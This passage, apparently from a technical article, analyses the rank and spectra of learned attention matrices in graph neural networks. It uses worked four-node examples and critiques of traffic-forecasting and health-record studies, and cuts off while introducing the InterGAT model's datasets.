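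Duan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which deleting up to 99.5% of a trained model's learned weights did not hurt its accuracy. For 207 sensors, this would leave about 214 weights, or roughly one per sensor. The rank is close to full if those weights are all in different columns, but it is 1 if they are all in one column. We can therefore infer little about a learned matrix's rank from its sparsity.

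### Exact, stable and effective rank

The rank of an N by N matrix falls below N only if its rows satisfy an exact equation, like the one in the four-node example. A matrix of independent random numbers from a continuous distribution therefore has full rank with probability one. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) call exact rank uninformative for this reason in *Mind the Gap*. Likewise, the rank of 155 out of 156 that Alisetti and colleagues report for InterGAT is not by itself evidence of learning.

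One alternative is the numerical rank, the number of singular values above a chosen threshold. If each token in a language model puts weight only on itself and earlier tokens, the attention matrix is triangular with a positive diagonal, so its exact rank is always full. *FMMformer* (2021) nevertheless found only a few large singular values in 256 by 256 attention matrices from a language model. Across 1,000 such matrices, removing wider bands around the diagonal generally left fewer singular values above one millionth, so much of the numerical rank came from attention between nearby tokens. The numerical rank depends on the threshold, though. For the applied four-node matrix, it is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and 2 at 0.75.

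Two other measures need no threshold:

stable rank = (σ₁² + … + σ_N²) / σ₁²

effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k), where p_k = σ_k / (σ₁ + … + σ_N)

Stable rank and effective rank stay the same when the whole matrix is multiplied by a nonzero number, and both lie between 1 and the exact rank. The raw four-node matrix has singular values 4, 2, 2 and 0, so its stable rank is (16 + 4 + 4)/16 = 1.5. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares of ½, ¼, ¼ and 0, and an effective rank of 2.83.

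| Matrix | Exact rank | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-node matrix, raw | 3 | 1.5 | 2.83 |
| Four-node matrix, after softmax | 4 | 2.68 | 3.95 |
| 206 nodes in 103 pairs | 206 | 206 | 206 |
| Equal weights between all 207 nodes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent random numbers, 207 nodes | 207 | about 52 | about 167 |
| Random positive weights, rows scaled to sum to 1, 207 nodes | 207 | about 2 | about 147 |

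The last two rows are approximations from the limiting distribution of singular values in large random matrices. The final row also assumes that the positive numbers have a standard deviation equal to their mean before scaling. The matrix in that row has one strong pattern, the average over all nodes, and 206 weak ones. Stable rank squares the singular values, so the weak patterns add little to it, while in effective rank they make up most of the total. One paper could therefore correctly call such a matrix "low-rank" and another "high-rank", depending on which measure each uses.

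The paired sensors still get the highest possible score on every measure, so stable and effective rank don't count links either.

### What a truncated matrix keeps

By the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping only the k largest terms of the singular value decomposition gives the rank-k matrix closest to the original, measured by the sum of squared differences. For the raw four-node matrix, the first term alone keeps the two groups but loses the bond between partners, because node 1 now puts the same weight of +1 on itself and on node 2. With speeds of 50, 60, 20 and 30, the output is (60, 60, −60, −60), whereas the full matrix gives (70, 50, −50, −70).

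The best second term is not unique, because two singular values are tied at 2. One choice restores the bond between nodes 1 and 2 but not the one between 3 and 4, even though the pairs are equivalent in the original matrix. It is safer not to truncate between singular values that are equal or nearly equal.

After softmax, the first term alone gives a matrix with 0.25 everywhere, which no longer distinguishes even the groups. Adding the second term restores them, with weights of 0.460 within pairs and on the diagonal and 0.040 across pairs. The output for the same speeds is then about (52.6, 52.6, 27.4, 27.4), compared with (56.1, 49.1, 30.9, 23.9) for the full matrix.

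*Intrinsic Interaction Geometry Controls the Low-Rank Complexity of Softmax Attention* (2026) defines an approximate rank of M as the smallest rank of any matrix B whose absolute differences from M sum to at most ε in every row. If every input is between −1 and 1, replacing M with B changes no output by more than ε. For the two-term approximation, the differences in each row sum to 0.70, so with speeds of up to 60 an output could be wrong by as much as 42. The actual error in the example is only 3.5, because sensors on the same road have similar speeds.

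An analyst can also truncate the scores before applying softmax. A proof in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) shows that the absolute changes in a row of weights sum to at most the largest change in that row of scores. Reducing the four-node scores to one term changes each score by at most 1, and the weights in row 1 become 0.440, 0.440, 0.060 and 0.060, a total change of 0.74. In a large matrix, the change is small if the dropped patterns are weak and spread over many nodes. It can be larger if a dropped pattern sits on only a few nodes, because the pattern may contain some node's strongest link, and softmax exaggerates the strongest links.

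### Low rank by design

In Graph WaveNet, Wu and colleagues compute the learned matrix from two tables, E₁ and E₂, with c columns each. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GraphSparseNet* that the product E₁E₂ᵀ has rank at most c, which can be far smaller than the number of sensors. A low rank in this product therefore reflects the designers' choice of c before training.

However, Graph WaveNet applies ReLU and softmax to the product, and these can raise the rank again. A related model, AGCRN, uses a single table E and computes softmax(ReLU(EEᵀ)). Suppose E has two columns and gives four nodes the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Then EEᵀ is

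```
        1    2    3    4
  1     1    0   -1    0
  2     0    1    0   -1
  3    -1    0    1    0
  4     0   -1    0    1
```

which has rank 2. ReLU replaces the negative entries with zeros and leaves the identity matrix, which has rank 4. Softmax then gives each node a weight of 0.475 on itself and 0.175 on each of the others. The rank is still 4, but the singular values are now 1, 0.300, 0.300 and 0.300, so the stable rank is only 1.27, compared with 2 for the original product. The exact rank has doubled while the stable rank has fallen.

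Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, proves that softmax can turn a matrix of any rank 2 or higher into a full-rank matrix. The proof places the nodes at different points on a circle or sphere and uses the inner products of their positions as scores. Multiplying the scores by a large enough number makes each node's weight on itself exceed all its other weights combined, which guarantees full rank. Wong calls the construction somewhat artificial because it can require very large scores.

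*Contrastive Attention Mitigates Spectral Bias in Spiking Transformers* (2026) states more broadly that softmax restores a low-rank score matrix to full rank. This is usually true, but not always. For example, if two nodes have identical rows of scores, they also have identical rows of weights, so the weight matrix is not full rank.

Softmax can even lower the rank. The original graph attention network starts from scores of the form p_i + s_j, a matrix of rank at most 2. If softmax follows directly and there is no mask, the weights are

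exp(p_i + s_j) / Σ_k exp(p_i + s_k) = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The p_i terms cancel in the softmax, so every node has the same weights and the attention matrix has rank 1. The LeakyReLU between the scores and the softmax prevents this only if some scores are positive and others negative. When they all have the same sign, the LeakyReLU multiplies them by the same number, so the p_i terms still cancel.

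Other designs leave out the softmax. *Adaptive Graph Convolution Networks for Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2023) adds the product of two narrow tables to a matrix based on the road graph, so the learned part keeps its low rank, although the sum may not. *Efficient Traffic Forecasting on Large-Scale Road Network by Regularized Adaptive Graph Convolution* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses the cosine similarity between the rows of a narrow table. Its network multiplies the features by the narrow tables one after another, so it never builds the full matrix, which would have 74 million entries for a dataset of 8,600 sensors in California.

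### Groups, hubs and failed training

When the design allows a high rank, a low rank can come from real structure. For example, if the weight between two nodes depends only on which of G groups each belongs to, nodes in the same group have identical rows, so the rank is at most G.

Influential nodes have a similar effect. In the matrix that Wu and colleagues trained for Graph WaveNet, most sensors put a high weight on sensor 9, which is near the intersection of several main roads, but few put a high weight on sensor 47, which is on a single road. If a column has the same high weight in every row, it adds a single rank-one term uwᵀ, where u is constant and w is concentrated on the influential node.

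Failed training can also produce a low rank. If all nodes end up with nearly the same features, their scores are also nearly the same, and softmax sets every weight to about 1/N. Kong and colleagues plotted a trained matrix of the AGCRN type and found that only a small fraction of its entries were large, so that network had not failed in this way.

The eigenvectors help to tell these cases apart. A row-stochastic matrix of rank 1 has identical rows. If the entries in the shared row are all equal, the layer only averages over all nodes. If a few entries are much higher than the rest, every node depends mostly on the same hubs. If the nodes form distinct groups that attend mostly to their own members, the matrix has several large eigenvalues, and nodes in the same group have similar entries in the corresponding eigenvectors.

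### Disagreement among forecasting models

Several models that forecast many series at once learn a matrix of weights between the series, and at least two papers treat high rank in this matrix as desirable. *FreEformer* (2025) found that its attention matrix usually had a lower rank than those of other leading forecasters. It treats this as a defect and adds a trained matrix to the attention matrix to correct it. *OLinear* (2025) replaces attention with a directly trained matrix and lists its high rank as an advantage because it better preserves the variety in the series' features. But an N × N matrix whose entries are trained separately will almost always have full exact rank, whether or not the model has learned anything useful.

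*vLinear* (2026) treats low rank in attention matrices as a sign of redundancy and forces the learned matrix to have rank 1. Because each row also sums to one, all the rows are identical, and this part of the model gives every series the same weighted average of all the series. For N series, the number of trained weights drops from N² to N. A forecasting model evidently doesn't need a high-rank matrix between series, since its other layers can still treat the series differently.

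OLinear suggests that attention may have a low rank because softmax concentrates each row's weight on a few entries. *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) makes a similar argument for stable rank. Both arguments hold only if the rows concentrate on the same columns. Doubling the four-node scores sharpens every row, but each node concentrates on a different partner, so the stable rank rises from 2.68 to 3.82.

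### Rank and accuracy in health records

Zhu and Razavian's study of health records comes closest to testing whether higher rank goes with better predictions in a graph attention network. Their main task was to predict Alzheimer's disease 12 to 24 months ahead, using the records of 1.61 million patients, of whom 8,174 developed it. Each patient's recorded items formed a fully connected graph of about 20 nodes on average.

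Zhu and Razavian compared a basic network with a regularized version. The regularized one adds random noise to the node features between two parts of the network and uses a penalty to pull the features towards a standard normal distribution. This keeps the features centred on zero but spread out. A node's features were on average 0.58 from their centre in the basic network and 3.10 in the regularized one.

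They then applied a singular value decomposition to the first layer's attention matrix for each test patient who had developed the disease and had more than ten recorded features. In the basic network, more than half of these matrices had only one singular value not close to zero, while most had at least five in the regularized network.

Predictions also improved. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the share of flagged patients who develop the disease across different alarm thresholds, rose from 0.4216 to 0.4580. The 99% confidence intervals, about ±0.005 for each network, do not overlap. Guessing would score about 0.005 because the disease is rare in the data. With thresholds set to catch 40% of cases, the share of flagged patients who were true cases rose from 68% to 75%.

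Zhu and Razavian also plotted the node features of two patients in the regularized network. The patient with more non-zero singular values had more clusters, and the clusters made medical sense. One contained codes for sepsis, another for diabetes and a third for urinary incontinence. Zhu and Razavian concluded that a larger number of significant singular values helps the network learn more expressive features.

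The results show that rank and accuracy rose together, but not that one caused the other. Regularization changed the noise in training, the spread of the features and the attention weights at once, and any of these could have improved the predictions. The rank analysis also left out patients who did not develop the disease, although the accuracy score depends on them too. The comparison of two patients may also reflect matrix size, since a patient with more recorded features has a larger matrix and so can have more singular values. A direct test would be to truncate the regularized network's attention matrices to rank 1 and measure how much accuracy the network loses.

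The scoring formula may explain part of the low rank. The network uses scores of the form p_i + s_j without a mask, so a patient's attention matrix has rank exactly 1 whenever all of that patient's scores have the same sign. Spreading the features out makes scores more likely to fall on both sides of zero. Regularization could therefore raise the rank through the LeakyReLU alone, even if the network has not learned more relations between diagnoses.

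### Random softmax attention

Softmax attention also has one dominant pattern before any training. Nait Saada and colleagues proved this for an attention matrix without a mask, computed with random weights from T nodes whose feature lists are at right angles to each other. The largest eigenvalue is always 1. As T grows, the others shrink to at most about

2σ / √T

where σ depends on the size of the random weights. With 207 nodes and σ equal to 1, this is 0.14. A spectral gap of 0.86 would therefore be normal in an untrained network of this kind, and larger graphs would have even larger gaps.

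The proof implies that if X is the layer's output, with one row per node, the stable rank of the covariance XXᵀ tends to 1 as T grows. The features of different nodes therefore become nearly identical, relative to their overall size, after a single layer. Nait Saada and colleagues call this rank collapse in width. They also found the gap in untrained language models given real sentences, whose feature lists are not at right angles.

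Multiplying a matrix by its transpose squares the singular values, so the stable rank of XXᵀ is not directly comparable with that of a learned matrix. For example, the raw four-node matrix M has a stable rank of 1.5, while MMᵀ has a stable rank of 1.125. In the random case, the stable rank of the attention matrix itself tends to 1 + σ², which is why the table above has 2 instead of 1.

Subtracting 1/T from every weight before comparing stable ranks removes the dominant pattern, which softmax forces on every matrix. In the theory, the stable rank of the covariance then grows in proportion to T instead of falling to 1. The subtraction raises the stable rank of the random positive matrix in the table from about 2 to about 52, but slightly lowers that of the applied four-node matrix, from 2.68 to 2.39.

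The theorem does not cover masked attention, where a node may have only a few neighbours even in a large graph. For example, if each sensor on a ring road copies the one upstream, every eigenvalue has absolute value 1, however many sensors there are.

### Rank collapse over many layers

The rank of M can differ from the rank of the node features. In H′ = M H W, the rank of the output cannot exceed the rank of M, H or W. If each sensor has only one feature, H has a single column and rank at most 1, even if M has full rank. A skip connection can preserve many independent features even when M has low rank, because the layer applies I + M instead of M.

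Repeated layers can lower the stable rank of the features even when the rank of M does not fall. If each node in the four-node example starts with its own feature, H is initially the identity matrix. If W and f also leave their inputs unchanged, H after m layers is Mᵐ. With the raw matrix, H has exact rank 3 after every layer, but its stable rank falls from 1.5 after one layer to 1.125 after two and 1.03 after three. Each layer doubles the contrast between the pairs relative to the differences within them, so every feature approaches a multiple of (1, 1, −1, −1).

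Roth and Liebig (2023), in *Rank Collapse Causes Over-Smoothing and Over-Correlation in Graph Neural Networks*, proved that choosing a different W in each layer does not generally prevent this. If every layer uses the same M and there is no non-linear function, the relative growth of two patterns depends only on their eigenvalues in M. In the limit of many layers, the rank of the features is at most the number of eigenvalues tied for the largest absolute value, except for choices of W that have probability zero. If there is no tie, all features become multiples of one another, which Roth and Liebig call over-correlation.

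Oversmoothing occurs when the surviving pattern is smooth. With the applied four-node matrix, the surviving pattern is constant, so all nodes approach the same features. The stable rank falls from 2.68 after one layer to 1.03 after ten, even though the matrix has full rank. With the raw matrix, the two pairs stay far apart, but the features still collapse to a single pattern. Negative weights can therefore prevent oversmoothing without preventing rank collapse.

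The matrix of paired sensors avoids this kind of collapse because all its eigenvalues have absolute value 1. But the W matrices can also cause a collapse. Nait Saada and colleagues replaced the attention matrix with the identity and found that the features still lost stable rank with depth, because a product of many random W matrices also favours a few directions.

Roth and Liebig propose adding the outputs of several matrices, each with its own W:

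H′ = M₁ H W₁ + M₂ H W₂ + …

When a layer has several attention matrices, different features can follow different patterns if the matrices have different dominant eigenvectors. Softmax heads don't allow this because they all have the same constant dominant eigenvector. One test trained eight-layer networks of this kind, with ReLU between layers, on nine datasets. Networks with two unrestricted matrices per layer fitted the training data almost perfectly within 250 steps. Those with one unrestricted matrix or two softmax matrices needed many more steps and were unstable on most datasets. The test measured how well the networks fit their training data, not how well they predict new data.

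They also found that the Dirichlet energy, a common measure of oversmoothing, can be misleading. In untrained networks on the Cora citation graph, it fell to zero mainly because the features shrank to zero, and it no longer did so when they doubled the random weights. Stable rank avoids this problem because it does not depend on the overall size of the features.

Rank does not always collapse in trained networks with non-linear layers. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) found that the features of time-series models start with low rank and gain rank with depth, as non-linear steps mix them. The study used this finding to decide how much to compress each layer of Chronos, a large forecasting model, and cut its memory use by 81% and its running time by 65% without losing accuracy.

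## How a learned matrix differs from a fixed adjacency matrix

Comparing the learned matrix M with the fixed adjacency matrix A can show what the network has learned beyond the connections it was given.

### What each spectrum describes

The spectrum of a fixed graph describes the graph's shape and can be computed before training starts. Suppose four sensors lie on a two-way ring road, with connections 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1. The Laplacian eigenvalues are 0, 2, 2 and 4, and the second-smallest measures how well connected the graph is. If the road between 4 and 1 closes, the ring becomes a line and this eigenvalue falls from 2 to 0.59. If the road between 2 and 3 closes as well, the graph splits into two pieces and the eigenvalue falls to 0.

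A low value indicates a bottleneck, meaning that few edges join one part of the graph to another. In a graph network, information from many distant nodes may have to squeeze through those few edges, a problem called oversquashing. *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs* (Vasileiou, Cervino and colleagues, 2026) lists bottlenecks among the things that spectral analysis explains well, along with oversmoothing and communities, which appear in the smoothest eigenvectors.

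The same calculations on a learned matrix describe its weights, but the network's design determines some of the results regardless of training. Softmax without a mask gives every pair of nodes a positive weight, so the learned graph is always connected. With a mask that follows an undirected graph and includes each node itself, the number of eigenvalues equal to 1 is the number of connected components in the given graph.

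Other features of the spectrum do depend on training, but they have several possible causes. M may have little weight between the two halves of a city because sensors in one half don't help forecast the other, because another head already carries that information, or because the training data contains no traffic jams that spread from one half to the other. So a bottleneck in M isn't necessarily a bottleneck in the traffic. Closing a road also changes A but not an interaction matrix, while new traffic data changes an attention matrix but not A.

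### Writing M in the eigenvectors of the fixed graph

Comparing the eigenvalues of A and M side by side says little, because matrices with the same eigenvalues can have quite different eigenvectors. A more informative method writes M in the eigenvectors of the fixed graph:

F = UᵀM U

The columns of U are the fixed graph's unit-length eigenvectors, ordered from smooth to rough. The entry F_kl = u_kᵀM u_l is the amount of eigenvector k in the output when the input is eigenvector l. A diagonal entry therefore shows how much of an eigenvector M passes on, and an off-diagonal entry shows how much of one eigenvector M converts into another. M can be recovered exactly from F, since M = U F Uᵀ.

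F shows whether a filter on the fixed graph could produce M. A filter multiplies each eigenvector of the graph by a number that depends only on its eigenvalue. Every polynomial in A, such as I + 2A − A², is a filter. Conversely, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that on a graph with N distinct eigenvalues, a polynomial of degree N − 1 can reproduce any filter exactly. With repeated eigenvalues, a lower degree is enough. If M is a filter, F is diagonal and has equal entries wherever the graph has equal eigenvalues. If F has any other form, no polynomial in A can produce M.

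Here is the raw four-node matrix M on the two-way ring:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue of the ring's adjacency matrix | Eigenvalue of its Laplacian | Eigenvalue of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | −2 | 4 | −2 |

The two middle patterns have the same frequency on the ring. Each rises and falls once on the way round, and shifting either pattern by one sensor gives the other, up to its sign. Any filter on the ring must therefore multiply both by the same number, but M multiplies them by 4 and −2. It can do this because it gives the road between sensors 1 and 2 a weight of 2 and the road between sensors 2 and 3 a weight of −1. The ring looks the same from every sensor, so nothing in it distinguishes these two roads, and a network that learned M would have learned a distinction that the ring lacks.

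The filter closest to M uses the average of 4 and −2 for both middle patterns, so its four multipliers are 0, 1, 1 and −2. As a polynomial, this is I + ½A − ½A². It has a weight of −1 between opposite sensors, the same as M, and a weight of ½ on all four roads, which is the average of M's road weights of 2 and −1. The squared entries of this filter sum to 6, compared with 24 for M, so the ring accounts for a quarter of M by this measure.

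A random matrix also has a low share, so a low share is not evidence of learning. On a 207-sensor graph with distinct eigenvalues, the closest filter to a random symmetric matrix would account for only about 1% of the squared weights. A share far above that would show that M follows the roads. If the network has a mask, even untrained weights follow the roads to some extent, so the baseline should be an untrained network with the same mask.

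### What the diagonal leaves out

Repeated eigenvalues cause the same difficulty here as in the eigenvectors of M. On the ring, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are equally valid choices for the two middle patterns. With these, the diagonal of F is 0, 1, 1 and −2, the same as that of the closest filter, and the difference between M and the filter appears instead in two off-diagonal entries of 3. An analyst should therefore treat the entries for patterns that share an eigenvalue as one block. Here the block's diagonal averages 1 for either choice.

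The diagonal also contains no information about direction, because u_kᵀM u_k is the same for M and its transpose. On the ring, the diagonal is 1, 0, 0 and −1 whether traffic is one-way and each sensor copies the one upstream, or two-way and each sensor averages its two neighbours. The one-way matrix differs in having a pair of off-diagonal entries, 1 and −1, which convert each middle pattern into the other.

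The diagonal of F may also fail to reveal a hub. If all four sensors put their whole weight on sensor 1, the diagonal is 1, 0, 0 and 0. It is the same if every sensor takes the average of all four, which is a filter that keeps only the smoothest pattern. The two cases differ in the full F. The hub gives a first row of four ones, because each of the four patterns comes out as a constant, while the average gives zeros everywhere except the first entry.

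Some studies use the eigenvectors of M instead of the fixed graph's. *Multi-hop Attention Graph Neural Network* defines its graph frequencies this way, which makes its weighted sum of powers of M a filter by definition. This describes the layer conveniently, but it cannot show how M differs from the given graph, because any matrix with a full set of eigenvectors is diagonal in them. Language models, such as those Noël studied, usually have no given graph to compare M with.

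### Early frequency profiles of graph attention

The method dates from at least 2020, when Balcilar, Renton and colleagues used it in *Bridging the Gap Between Spectral and Spatial Domains in Graph Neural Networks* to compare popular designs. They called F the full frequency profile and its diagonal the standard frequency profile. Their test graphs were a ring of 1,001 nodes and two citation networks, Cora and Citeseer, and they took U from the normalized Laplacian.

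For Kipf and Welling's graph convolution, they derived an approximate formula for the diagonal:

F(λ) ≈ 1 − λd/(d + 1)

where λ is the eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian, between 0 and 2, and d is the average number of edges per node. On a ring, d is 2 and the formula is exact. The four-node ring has λ equal to 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the convolution multiplies the average by 1, the two middle patterns by ⅓ and the alternating pattern by −⅓. The multiplier reaches zero at λ = 1.5 on any ring. For Citeseer, where d is 2.77, the formula puts this point at 1.36, close to the 1.35 that Balcilar and colleagues found numerically. Because the smoothest patterns keep the most of their size, they described the convolution as a low-pass filter.

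The full profile had no off-diagonal entries on the ring but had some on Cora and Citeseer, even though this convolution has no learned node-to-node weights. These entries arise because nodes in Cora and Citeseer have different numbers of edges, so adding an edge from each node to itself changes the normalization by different amounts. Off-diagonal entries in a learned matrix therefore need to be compared with those of the ordinary convolution on the same graph.

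Balcilar and colleagues simulated the attention matrices that a graph attention network might produce. They drew 250 random pairs of W and a, computed the attention matrix for each pair on Cora's real features, and plotted the mean and standard deviation of the profiles. The mean diagonal had a similar shape to the ordinary convolution's, with more variation around it. The full profile was asymmetric, with most of the variation to the right of the diagonal. When smooth patterns are ordered first, as is usual, those entries turn rougher inputs into smoother outputs.

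These weights were untrained, so the profiles show attention before any learning. The mean is unsurprising because no neighbour has a consistent advantage over many random draws, so the average weights should be roughly equal. Equal weights differ from the ordinary convolution only in how they correct for the number of edges. Part of the asymmetry also comes from the number of edges, since a node with two edges gives each neighbour about ⅓, while a node with nine gives each about a tenth. The simulation is most useful today as a noise baseline for the profile of a trained head.

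### Attention that does not follow the graph

A simpler comparison is to check whether the largest learned weights fall on the given edges. El and colleagues did this for trained graph transformers with one or two layers and one or two heads. They averaged the attention matrices of the heads in each layer and multiplied the results across layers to get one matrix per network, an Attention Graph. They then set every entry above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0, choosing the threshold so that there were roughly as many ones as edges in the given graph.

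To compare the two graphs they used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted edges that are real with the share of real edges that the prediction finds. It is 100% for a perfect match. One type of network could attend freely to any node. Another could also attend to any node, but received a bonus in its scores for nodes that were close in the graph. The table gives the results for one layer and one head. The chance level is a separate calculation of what the same number of randomly placed edges would score:

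| Dataset | F1, free attention (%) | F1 by chance (%) | F1, distance bonus (%) | Accuracy, free | Accuracy, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.13 | 0.14 | 46.75 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Citeseer | 0.22 | 0.08 | 28.24 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Chameleon | 0.76 | 0.70 | 51.01 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Squirrel | 0.07 | 0.80 | 84.11 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Cornell | 0.21 | 0.89 | 57.44 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Texas | 0.61 | 0.97 | 58.37 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
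| Wisconsin | 1.48 | 0.82 | 58.06 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Free attention never scored an F1 above 4% at any network size. Low scores alone don't show that it ignored the edges, because these graphs are so sparse that even a moderate preference for neighbours could leave F1 below 1%. El and colleagues also reported a measure without this problem, the average weight on non-neighbours divided by the average weight on neighbours. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and the free networks in the table ranged from 0.68 on Citeseer to 1.28 on Cornell. So free attention mostly ignored the given edges, though it somewhat favoured them on Citeseer.

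The high F1 scores with the distance bonus are weak evidence that training recovers the graph. If all the learned attention scores were equal, the bonus alone would rank every neighbour above every more distant node. Part of the drop in F1 with depth, for example from 84% to 49% on Squirrel, also follows from the method, because multiplying two matrices that favour neighbours puts weight on neighbours of neighbours.

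On Cora, free attention did not follow the citations and accuracy fell by 16 percentage points, so the graph it learned was no better. On Wisconsin the two networks were about equally accurate, although their F1 scores were 1.5% and 58%. Networks with different designs can evidently learn very different matrices for the same task. The free networks also developed what El and colleagues call reference nodes, which receive high attention from all the others. El and colleagues suggest that the networks classify nodes by comparing them with these references. In F, each reference node would add entries mostly to the row of the constant pattern, like the hub on the ring.

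F1 and F can disagree because F1 compares the positions of the weights, while F compares their effects. Suppose a learned matrix on the ring connects only opposite sensors, 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Its F1 score is 0 because none of its edges is a road, but it is a filter on the ring because it equals ½A² − I. A matrix that connects only 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 has an F1 score of 67%, but it is not a filter on the ring. El and colleagues list spectral analysis of their Attention Graphs as future work.

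### Attention as a way to repair a noisy graph

When the given graph contains errors, a good learned matrix ought to differ from it. Khalafi and colleagues study this case with the same change of basis. The network receives a noisy adjacency matrix, Ã, and must recover the clean one, A. Its input features are the eigenvectors of Ã, the columns of Ũ, and its matrix of raw attention scores is

Ũ S Ũᵀ

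where S is the product of two trained matrices. Writing these scores in the noisy graph's eigenvectors gives back S, so here the full frequency profile is itself a trained parameter. For any one graph the ideal S is ŨᵀAŨ, the clean graph written in the noisy eigenvectors. Standard attention has to use the same S for every graph, which is why it learns an average.

Khalafi and colleagues also work out what S should be if it can depend on the noisy eigenvalues. They assume a large graph made of a few communities, plus a random symmetric matrix whose own eigenvalues lie between −2v and 2v. The ideal S is then diagonal. It is zero for noisy eigenvalues inside that range, and for a positive eigenvalue λ̃ above it, the entry is

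√(λ̃² − 4v²)

In the earlier example with 207 sensors, v is 1.44 and noise raises the eigenvalue of a pattern from 2 to 3.04. The formula reduces this to 0.97, less than half the true value, because noise also turns the eigenvector by about 46 degrees. Using the true eigenvalue of 2 with the turned eigenvector would add more error than it removes.

The scores can only reweight the noisy eigenvectors, not rotate them back towards the clean ones. Softmax can partly do this when the clean graph consists of separate blocks, because it pulls each row towards an average over its block. But if the scores are scaled down too far, every node averages over the whole graph, and if they are scaled up too far, each node copies a single node determined by the noise. Khalafi and colleagues prove that some intermediate scaling reduces the error when the blocks are equal and the noise is small.

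Their experiments compare a standard graph transformer with one whose scores can adapt to the spectrum. The second multiplies the node features by the noisy adjacency matrix as well as by trained weights before it computes the scores. Both had to restore graphs from five datasets in which random edges had been added or removed. Spectral variation is an estimate of how much the best S differs between graphs, and shuffling the eigenvalues among graphs shows what the estimate would be by chance:

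| Dataset | Spectral variation (× 100) | After shuffling (× 100) | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.074 |
| Enzymes | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.107 |
| Proteins | 1.64 | 0.33 | 0.057 |
| IMDB | 2.94 | 1.17 | 0.225 |
| Collab | 4.83 | 1.13 | 0.204 |

The adaptive network did better on every dataset. Its improvement had a correlation of 0.81 with the spectral variation, which falls to 0.71 after subtracting the shuffled values. With only five datasets, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation as strong as 0.81, positive or negative, about one time in ten. The adaptive network also had 42,692 trained parameters against 25,796, so some of its advantage may come from its size. The experiments test a prediction of the theory about accuracy, but they do not check whether the trained scores shrink eigenvalues as the formula predicts.

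### Are these really frequencies?

Jiang and colleagues object to calling a graph's eigenvectors frequencies. In sound or images, a frequency belongs to a wave that keeps its form when shifted in time or space. A general graph has no such shift. For example, you can't move every node of a citation network "one step along", so its eigenvectors are not waves in this sense. A ring is an exception. Every value can move one sensor round, so its eigenvectors are true discrete waves. The four-node example is a ring, so the frequency interpretation fits it better than it fits most real graphs.

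In an earlier *Position* paper, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that these eigenvectors contribute less to spectral graph networks than the networks' designers believed. Jiang and colleagues agree, and call for an end to research on spectral networks for classifying nodes. They attribute the success of such networks to ordinary averaging over neighbours. They also trace the good results of MagNet and HoloNet, two well-known designs for directed graphs, to programming errors that turned the intended spectral method into a simpler one.

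Jiang and colleagues also argue that low-pass behaviour comes from this averaging and does not follow from graph frequencies. One popular argument for the graph-frequency explanation does fail, because it shows that adding self-connections lowers the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, not how much a layer shrinks each pattern. But Balcilar and colleagues calculated that shrinkage in 2020. Jiang and colleagues instead treat successive rounds of averaging like successive moments in time, so that adding a node's old features to its neighbours' resembles adding two consecutive samples of a sound. On the ring, averaging over neighbours leaves the constant pattern unchanged and flips the sign of the alternating one, so adding the old and new values doubles the first and cancels the second. This explanation is clear, but it works because the averaging matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −1 for those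 two patterns, so it describes the same calculation as the graph-frequency explanation.

Most of the comparison between A and M still holds despite the objection, because it doesn't depend on the eigenvectors being waves. UᵀMU is an exact change of basis for any graph. Whether M is a filter depends on whether A determines it, whatever we call the eigenvectors. We can replace "low frequency" with "differs little between connected nodes", which is what a small Laplacian eigenvalue means. However, intuitions from sound may not carry over to graphs. For example, two eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues need not look alike, and the tenth eigenvector of one graph need not correspond to the tenth of another.

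Another of their criticisms, that eigenvectors are unstable, affects the comparison more directly. Suppose the roads 1–2 and 3–4 have a weight of 1.01 in A, while the other two still have a weight of 1. The two middle patterns then have eigenvalues of 0.01 and −0.01 instead of a tie at 0, and a polynomial can now give them different multipliers. One that reproduces M exactly is about

I + 300A − 0.5A² − 74A³

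So changing two roads by 1% lets a filter produce M, which no filter could do before. But the filter needs enormous coefficients that almost cancel, and another tiny change in the roads would ruin the match. Treating nearly equal eigenvalues as tied, and counting only filters whose multipliers change gradually from one eigenvalue to the next, is more sensible. By that standard, a filter still can't produce M, because M has different eigenvalues for eigenvectors whose eigenvalues in the road matrix are nearly equal.

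## A traffic forecasting model read through its spectrum

Alisetti and colleagues presented InterGAT, a traffic forecasting model, in a workshop paper in June 2025. The paper is the fullest published attempt to interpret a learned matrix in this way. They trained one interaction matrix per attention head, decomposed one of them, and drew conclusions from its eigenvalues, eigenvectors and rank. They did not compare the results with a random matrix, so the random-matrix comparisons below are separate calculations based on the numbers they reported.

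### The model and its forecasts

The first dataset contains average taxi speeds on 156 major roads in Shenzhen, recorded every 15 minutes in January 2015. The second contains speeds from 207 highway sensors in Los Angeles County, recorded every 5 minutes during one week of March 2012. The model uses the last 12 readings to predict speeds 15 to 60 minutes ahead.

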